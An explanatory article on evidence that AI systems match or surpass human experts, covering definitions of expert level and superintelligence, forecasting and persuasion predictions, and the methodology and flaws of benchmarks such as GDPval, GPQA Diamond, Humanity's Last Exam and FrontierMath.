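# Evidence that AI systems match or surpass human experts in research, politics and persuasion

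## What is claimed about AI and the best human experts

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and human experts began with games. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have extended the comparison to professional work such as mathematics, science, political argument, negotiation, and forecasting elections and wars. Some heads of AI companies think that systems more capable than Nobel laureates may be only a year or two away. Some computer scientists respond that human experts already perform close to the best possible level in parts of this professional work. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and readers can easily draw broader conclusions from them than the measurements support.

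### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Nearly all the systems discussed here are language models. Developers train them on a very large body of text until they predict well which piece of text comes next, then train them further to follow instructions and reach correct answers. By itself, a model only takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and lets it work through many steps towards a goal. For example, the model writes a search request, other software runs the search and returns the results as text, and the model continues from there. The software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold.

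In July 2026, Scott Alexander asked a forecasting agent from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, as he describes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Within two minutes the agent had started three more agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, for $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 5 to 10%. The forecasts are strikingly close, but nobody will know before 2040 whether any of them was right. Alexander also reports that the forecasting website Metaculus estimates a good harness is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying model, so a test score reflects both the model and its harness.

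A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare systems. A score means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks are. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect record would not be impressive. Researchers therefore need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

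### Three claims that need different evidence

The most modest claim is that a system has reached expert level on a task, meaning that it does the task as well as a typical qualified professional. Researchers can check this by comparing the system with a sample of ordinary professionals. To show that it beats the top human experts, the few best people in the field, they have to give the same test under fair conditions to those people or others nearly as good.

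A much larger claim is that a system beats the top experts across a whole profession, at everything that makes someone a leading physicist or a successful minister. No single test can establish this, and AlphaGo is the standard example of why. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else. Language models are far broader than AlphaGo, but showing that they beat experts across a profession still takes more evidence than a result on one task. In text conversations that the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2026, models moved people's opinions further than champion debaters did, but this tested only one part of what politicians do.

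*Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes systems that do most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy from full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means "autonomously performing roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level". An agent that matches a chemist at each step but relies on a chemist to choose the next step would count as a system with limited autonomy.

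### Definitions of expert level and superintelligence

The most widely used scale comes from the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google, in *Levels of AGI* (2023). ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* lists its six levels: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the percentile thresholds for three of them. A competent system reaches "at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults", an expert system the 90th and a virtuoso system the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone. Morris and her colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately, so a program can rank near the top for one task without counting as general.

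This scale is easy to misread. "Expert" here means better than nine in ten skilled people, while the ordinary sense of expert level, that of a typical professional, is closer to what Morris and colleagues call Competent. The 99th percentile is also still well short of the best. In a profession of 100,000 people, a system that just reaches it would rank behind a thousand of them. Even for Go, papers disagree about the upper levels. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* calls AlphaGo superhuman, while the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* places it at Virtuoso, the same level as Deep Blue.

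Most definitions of AGI set the bar below expert level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to be at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many of them because current models are. By that account, an AGI could be average overall but far better than any human at some tasks, so its arrival would leave largely open whether AI can match top scientists.

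Superintelligence is the term for the highest level of AI ability. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Bostrom (1998), defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He listed social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not persuade a committee would therefore not qualify. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* drops the list and defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI* also requires this breadth and explicitly excludes AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

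Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual could, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He did allow an ensemble of networked computers, so a large group of AI agents might qualify if it worked as a single intellect.

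Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described a model that is, in pure intelligence, "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", with examples ranging from biology to writing. He repeated this definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but also asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". This is a much stronger claim, because it sets the bar above every laureate and includes politics, which the definition's examples leave out. Fortune (2026) summarised the image as the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which is a weaker claim than Amodei's, since a laureate's knowledge is only part of what wins the prize. Amodei thought such systems could be one to two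 years away, or considerably further.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes between the milestone of an AI that dominates the top human experts and the further milestone of superintelligence. The distinction is useful because narrowly beating the best people would have very different consequences from far surpassing them, and a contest against humans may not show which has happened once the AI wins every round.

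### The parts of a scientist's and a politician's work

Dividing a profession into abilities makes claims about it testable. The division below is rough, and the abilities overlap in practice. It relies on a distinction between checkable tasks, whose results someone can verify quickly and clearly, and judgement tasks, whose quality only experts or later events can assess.

| Ability | Kind of task | Tests so far |
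|---|---|---|
| **Scientist** | | |
| Choosing questions | Judgement | Few; experts rate proposed ideas, but a choice may take years to prove good |
| Planning | Mostly judgement | Some, mainly on written plans |
| Experimenting | Mixed | Many on computers, fewer at the laboratory bench |
| Proving | Checkable | Many, including on unsolved problems |
| Judging results | Mixed | Some, such as attempts to reproduce published computations |
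| **Politician** | | |
| Persuading | Judgement, though researchers can measure changes of opinion | Many, mostly online with willing participants |
| Negotiating | Mixed | Games and mediation experiments |
| Judging events | Checkable once the event has happened | Many forecasting contests |
| Deciding | Judgement | Simulated crises |
| Holding trust and office | Judgement, by voters and colleagues over years | No established benchmark |

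The tests mostly cover tasks that are easy to score, such as proofs and forecasts, rather than those with no answer graders can look up, such as setting a research agenda or deciding whether to go to war. Developers also find it easier to train models on tasks with clear answers, so the abilities with the most evidence may also be the ones at which the systems are strongest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, regards the spread of progress from checkable tasks to "fuzzy" ones as the critical question about AI today. He is interested in persuasion because it is a rare fuzzy task for which laboratory results can be compared with events outside. He finds a large gap between the two, which he attributes partly to study participants having already agreed to listen. Persuasion therefore involves at least two abilities, winning attention and changing minds, and the experiments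 have mostly tested the second.

A system that can do the parts of a piece of work may still be unable to combine them into a finished whole. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor test this with trials of long, messy tasks. In *At a glance*, they list an account of two such trials, from August 2026, titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

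### Altman's prediction about persuasion

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post in full.

Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it reached general superintelligence, but he gave no date and did not say whom it would have to out-persuade, or about what. Part of the prediction could hardly be wrong if general superintelligence includes social skills, as it does in Bostrom's definition, because superhuman persuasion then cannot come later. But "well before" also requires AI to surpass the best human persuaders for some time while remaining clearly below the best humans in much else. Tadepalli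 judges that the leading models are already superhuman persuaders on paper, but sees no sign of it in elections. Whether the first half of the prediction has come true therefore depends on whether persuasion in a study is enough.

In an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman said that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). This comparison of the two dangers does not change his forecast of the order.

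### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about human limits

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted nearly the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They had in mind "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

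Their reason is that human limits in chess are unusually severe, so a computer can far outperform people. In many other areas, they argue, chance in the events themselves creates a high "irreducible error", and trained people's error is already close to that minimum.

The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasts, makes the idea exact. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has probability p, and a forecaster says q. The expected score is then

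p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and lower is better. If p is 0.3, a perfect forecaster still expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 0.4 expects 0.22. Only the second term measures skill. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that for good teams of forecasters this term is already so small that no machine can gain much by removing it.

Alexander objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for the best possible Brier score, so there is no reason to expect that they reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that he had taken their claim to be about biology. They use "human ability" to mean what people can do with their tools, including AI. They added that the irreducible error is not permanently fixed, since better polling lowers it and training helps forecasters use the better data. They deny that forecasting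 rewards enormous amounts of computation the way chess does.

The reply answers the savanna argument, but it also makes the prediction harder to refute, because a human team that may consult the AI it is competing against should seldom lose by much. The original wording is better suited to a test, because "simple automated tools" would not ordinarily include a leading model in a specialised harness. The dispute extends to definitions. Bostrom measured AI against the best human brain, while Narayanan and Kapoor measure it against people with their tools, and one premise of their guide is that "superintelligence is incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

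They have stood by the prediction. The September 2025 guide quotes and defends both halves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still called the general framework correct, unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving their own successors. No title in the two authors' list of main essays, which runs to August 2026, indicates a change to either half.

On forecasting, AI is now close to the level at which Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found the results more consistent with parity than with outperformance. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI matched or beat top humans on ordinary questions but still trailed the best on conditional ones, which ask what would follow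 if something else happened first. Parity is compatible with the prediction, and so is a small lead, because Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not "meaningfully" outperform humans. Alexander, who disagrees with them on most things, admits that he has found no decisive refutation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he expects to learn within a year or two whether AI forecasters will level off at or slightly above the best humans or keep improving until they are far beyond them.

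Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about persuasion is narrower than Altman's prediction, and both could turn out to be right. Altman's prediction covers persuasion in general, while their claim is about getting people to act against their own interest. If an AI shifts opinions on tax policy more than a champion debater does, that supports Altman's prediction but has little bearing on their claim. Persuading people to give real money to charity is more relevant, since the giver ends up poorer, but someone who gives to a cause they care about has not obviously acted against their own interest. A direct test would need to have an AI and skilled human persuaders try to talk people into the same thing that is bad for them, and an ethics board would probably allow that only if the stakes were very small.

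## How an AI system is compared with human experts

Researchers who compare an AI system with human experts have to choose the tasks, recruit the people, set the time and tools for each side, run the system, grade the work and estimate how much of the result could be due to chance. A poor choice at any step can lead to a headline claim that the experiment does not support. GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI released in September 2025, is a useful example because its developers describe most of their choices in detail.

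### Choosing tasks that measure what the test names

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. They are the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total wages within each of the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a deliverable such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and takes a professional about seven hours on average. The occupations include no research scientists or elected politicians, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how an AI system compares with the best people in either profession.

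A test has construct validity if a high score is evidence of the ability the test is named after. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to. Most defined the ability being tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One example in the review is a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers nothing published after 2024.

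*Construct validity* can also be checked with statistics.

The method described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) is based on how scores on different tests correlate. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. The scores should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. Without discriminant validity, the mathematics tests could all be measuring something more general, such as how well a model follows instructions.

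### Recruiting the human baseline

GDPval's professionals had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The human baseline for each task is a single deliverable by the person who wrote the task, who already knew the job. It is probably stronger than what a typical professional would produce on an unfamiliar assignment, but OpenAI did not set out to find the best lawyers or engineers in the country.

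Experts paid a flat fee have a reason to finish quickly, and if their work is careless, the AI looks better by comparison. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hired specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports and told them they would receive full pay only if they passed hidden tests.

Readers can judge a baseline only if the developer describes it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how the participants' test differed from the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared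 in none of the reports. Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed included any comparison with human performance.

### Beating the average expert and beating the best

Suppose experts' scores on a test follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and an AI scores 85. The AI is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, near the 93rd percentile. Its developer could truthfully announce that it scored higher than 93% of experts.

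Now suppose that 50 experts take the test. On average about three of them will score above 85, and the chance that the AI beats all 50 is 0.933⁵⁰, or about 3%. The expected score of the best of the 50 is

70 + 10 × 2.25 = 92.5

where 2.25 is the average maximum of 50 random draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum keeps rising as the group grows. The best of 10 experts should score about 85, the best of 100 about 95, and the best of 1,000 about 102. An AI at 85 is therefore level with the best person in a group of 10 and far behind the best in a group of 1,000. If the test has only 100 points, the last figure is impossible, and the test cannot show how good the best people are.

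The top human score also partly reflects luck. If chance accounts for a quarter of the variance in scores, the top scorer among the 50 should score only about 87 on a second test, much closer to the AI's score. To compare the AI fairly with the best experts, researchers would therefore need to select those experts on earlier results and then give them a new test.

### Time, tools and attempts

It is not obvious what an equal budget would be for a person and a machine, because it could mean equal time or equal money. For the public subset of 220 GDPval tasks, professionals estimated that the work took them an average of 404 minutes per task, and the average cost was $361 at typical wages. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) puts the models at roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper. At those rates, a person given only as much time as the model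 needs would barely have begun the task, while a model given as much money as the person costs could make about 100 attempts.

The speed figure also leaves out the time people spend checking the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional needs 109 minutes to review a deliverable. If the professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever the model's work is worse, this is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With the older GPT-4o, it is slower than working alone.

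Developers sometimes report the best of many attempts. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a compiled program functions without its source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 model of that name solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol's attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. Sol must therefore have failed repeatedly on many of the same tasks.

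Allowing a model several attempts is fair when someone can easily recognise the right answer, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It is less useful for judgement tasks, where it takes an expert to pick the best of four memos. A stricter measure counts a question only if the model gets it right every time. On a test of spreadsheet analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

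Comparisons between AI systems can be uneven as well. IBTimes UK notes that on one test of professional work, OpenAI's score for GPT-6.2 Astra covered all 122 tasks, while the score for its rival Claude Fable 5.2 covered 113, and the two models ran at different effort settings. Scores can also depend on the harness and the prompt. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). On GDPval, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points.

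### Four ways of grading

An answer key suits tasks with one correct result. It is easy to apply and gives consistent scores, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used exact matching for at least some of their scores. A key does not measure how the system reached its answer, so a lucky guess scores as well as a sound argument. Keys can also contain errors, which cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

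GDPval compares AI and human work by blind pairwise preference. Graders who work in the occupation being tested receive the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and rank the deliverables. One comparison takes over an hour on average. This method can assess work that has no single right answer, but it shows only which piece the grader preferred, and that piece may still be poor. It also counts a narrow loss the same as a severe one. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

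The blinding was imperfect too. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Graders may also have rewarded appearance. Claude Opus 4.1, the highest-scoring model in the first results, was strongest on layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. In *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, The Decoder considers it likely that neat formatting won points even where the content was no better. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not test it, and clients pay professionals partly for good layout.

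An expert-written rubric divides the quality of an answer into separate criteria. For Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 10 to 30 criteria per question, each worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful advice. An AI model then marks each answer against the criteria. Its marks agreed with those of human experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other. An answer earns no credit for a good idea that the rubric's writer did not think of. It can also earn many small points despite a fatal mistake, unless the scoring rules prevent this. On the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure.

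Researchers can also measure the effect of the work instead of judging the work itself. In a persuasion experiment, they compare participants' average agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group that did not talk to the persuader, because some opinions would have changed anyway. Such a comparison is the most direct evidence that something worked, but it does not show whether the persuader told the truth, or whether the effect would last or occur outside the study. For some abilities, such as choosing research questions, the effect also appears too late to be a useful measure.

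### GDPval's scores and its critics

In the first results, graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as better than or as good as the human's. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 the first model to perform at or above human expert level on well-specified tasks. The score counts ties as well as wins, so a model that tied with the human on every task would score 100%.

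More recent results compare AI models with one another, so they don't show how far the newest models are from human experts. OpenAI left GDPval out of its tables for GPT-6 Astra and now uses an internal second version with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that version. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval and ranks models by Elo rating, the system used in chess. GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 44% of their contests. It took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so its lower rating may reflect less work rather than less ability.

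The most detailed criticism comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a rival benchmark. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or lists of occupations. They test eleven fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including biology, law and chip design, and deliberately leave out government. The best model scores 12%. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the firm also objects that each GDPval prompt supplies every detail the model needs, whereas finding those details is a large part of a real job. One GDPx task has the model search about 2,000 files on a company takeover.

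OpenAI's own experiment supports this objection. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. But the 12% on GDPx doesn't measure the gap between AI and human experts either, unless experts attempt the same tasks within the same eight-hour limit.

### Contamination, saturation and chance

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, which may let the model remember a solution instead of finding one. The risk is higher when benchmarks reuse material, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they examined took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. The simplest check is to test a model on questions written after its training data ends. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working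 attacks. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI also tested models on flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop, but a reader who saw only the 100% would have greatly overestimated Astra's ability to exploit recent flaws.

A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 94% has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points either way, so differences of this size could easily be chance. Similarly, once ordinary experts also score near the maximum, the test cannot show whether the AI is better than the best experts.

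Pairwise tests have no fixed maximum score, because researchers can replace the opponent with a stronger one, but chance also affects them. With 220 tasks, a win rate near 50% can have a margin of error of up to 6.6 points, so the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 was compatible with parity. Readers often cannot make this judgement, because only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Developers can also bias scores upwards by choosing the best setting after seeing the results, and OpenAI states that its scores for GPT-6 Astra are the highest it achieved at any effort level.

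### When the graders are wrong

Two human experts who graded the same GDPval comparison agreed 71% of the time. Suppose, as a simplification, that one deliverable is always truly better, and that each grader independently picks it with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

which gives a ≈ 0.82. An AI whose work was better on every single task would then win only 82% of its comparisons. Some of the disagreement is surely a difference in taste, but the effect is general. Noisy grading pulls every result towards 50%, so it flatters a weak system and hides part of a strong system's lead.

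Expert answer keys can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in reports on questions from their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims were false, usually because the researchers had inserted a realistic error, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. But the specialists did not know this proportion, and false claims were much rarer in the rest of the material. The result shows that qualified readers easily accept plausible mistakes in long technical reports.

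The specialists did much better as auditors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three rounds in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of successive AI agents and changed their own answers only if the agent had the stronger case. The researchers also had their agent check claims from two older fact-checking benchmarks. They then examined its disagreements with the answer key and found that many were due to faulty or ambiguous labels. Accounting for these raised the agent's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on one benchmark and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other.

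Because the AI now helps to write the answer key, Huang and colleagues warn that repeated revisions may gradually fit a benchmark to the habits of the agents that propose them. They plan fresh expert reviews to correct for this. Auditing also cannot catch an error that nobody notices. In one round, the specialist and the agent were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the audit corrected none of them.

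## Examination questions written by experts

Many tests of AI in science work like university examinations. Specialists write questions that each have one checkable answer, other people try to answer them, and the organisers remove questions that are faulty or too easy. In recent exams, a question has usually counted as too easy if an existing AI model could answer it. The main tests of this kind are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and FrontierScience.

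### GPQA Diamond and its human baseline

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, short for "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A", in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, in a human trial, people who had a PhD in the relevant field or were studying for one answered 65% correctly, or 74% after allowing for questions where they later saw a clear mistake. It reports a score of 34% for skilled people from other fields, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely.

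GPQA Diamond consists of 198 of these questions, chosen because both expert checkers answered them correctly and most non-experts did not. This selection inflates the human baseline, because questions are more likely to be included if a checker guesses correctly and excluded if a checker makes a careless mistake. LabIndex, an unofficial collection of benchmark data, lists an expert score of 81.3% on the subset. Strictly applying the selection rule would have produced a score of 100%, so the subset must include some questions that an expert checker answered incorrectly. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page lists a lower baseline of 69.7%.

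The newest models score well above all of these figures. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, on the larger set. In September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because the scores are saturated. Some of the nine misses may not be mistakes, because about 8% of the questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid, according to an estimate cited by LabIndex. A model that answered every valid question correctly and in effect guessed on the rest would score about 94%.

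GPQA Diamond is therefore good evidence that models beat typical PhD-level specialists at short multiple-choice questions in the specialists' own fields. The baseline does not come from leading scientists, so the benchmark doesn't show how models compare with them.

### What filtering against models does to the scores

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be a much harder test. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question went to human reviewers only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model succeeded. Contributors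 made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. The reviewers chose the final set from these.

Filtering of this kind lowers a model's score even though the model has not become any worse. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question in one half of a collection and a 10% chance in the other half. It should score 50%. The organisers now run it once and remove every question that it answers correctly. Of every 100 questions, about 5 from the easier half and 45 from the harder half remain. On a second run, the model should get

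0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9

of these 50 questions right, so its score falls to 18%. Other models lose points too if they know and lack the same things, while a model with different strengths loses fewer.

In the first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The best score was 13.4%, by o3-mini, which was tested only on the text questions and was not used to filter the questions. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Because of the filtering, GPT-4o's 2.7% also does not measure how far it was from a human expert.

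Phan and colleagues compare models only with one another. *ReThinker* (2026) states that human experts average over 90% on Humanity's Last Exam, but that figure is doubtful because nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects, and the specialists who audited the exam disagreed with more than 10% of its answers. The paper also reports about 25.4% for Grok 4, a July 2025 model, on the text-only questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead. Since the questions differ, scores on the two versions should not be combined into one trend.

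### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in the set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

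In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used an AI agent and independent specialists to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the exam's filtering rule. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

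Some questions were tricky but not deep. In the forum thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus quotes one about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists had made at most a few atoms of it by then.

After their own audits and revisions, Phan and colleagues estimated lower rates, with experts disagreeing with 15.4% of the public answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They defend using several reviewers because one sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. That is a fair argument for requiring more than one dissent, but even a 15.4% disagreement rate limits what the exam can measure. A model that agreed with the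 auditors on every question would score only about 85%, and a higher score could partly reflect agreement with mistakes in the answer key.

### FrontierMath and its 2026 correction

The research institute Epoch AI developed FrontierMath with over 70 mathematicians, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The model may run code and submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. Epoch AI says a typical problem would take a specialist several hours and the hardest ones several days. These estimates of difficulty do not show what score a mathematician would get.

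OpenAI paid for the work, which has caused controversy. *Thinking Machines* reports that OpenAI had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, that Epoch AI withheld 50 problems for independent tests, and that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the material. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. There is no evidence here that OpenAI broke the agreement, but its scores deserve more caution than those of a developer that has never seen the problems.

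Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted all 350 original problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tiers 1-3, but AI helped to find errors they had missed. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the count rose after people checked them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, published on 12 June, reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 147 problems (42%), correcting 135 and removing 12.

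The correction raised all scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The errors had therefore understated the models' ability, and comparing an old score with a new one exaggerates progress. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 led on the old version of the main set in September 2025, with 24.83%. On the old Tier 4, a system built for mathematicians solved 23 of 48 problems in a blind test that Epoch AI ran (*AI co-mathematician* (2026)). The system used its own tools and had no limit on how much text it could generate, whereas Epoch AI's standard test stops at a million tokens (pieces of words). Its score is therefore not comparable with the usual ones either.

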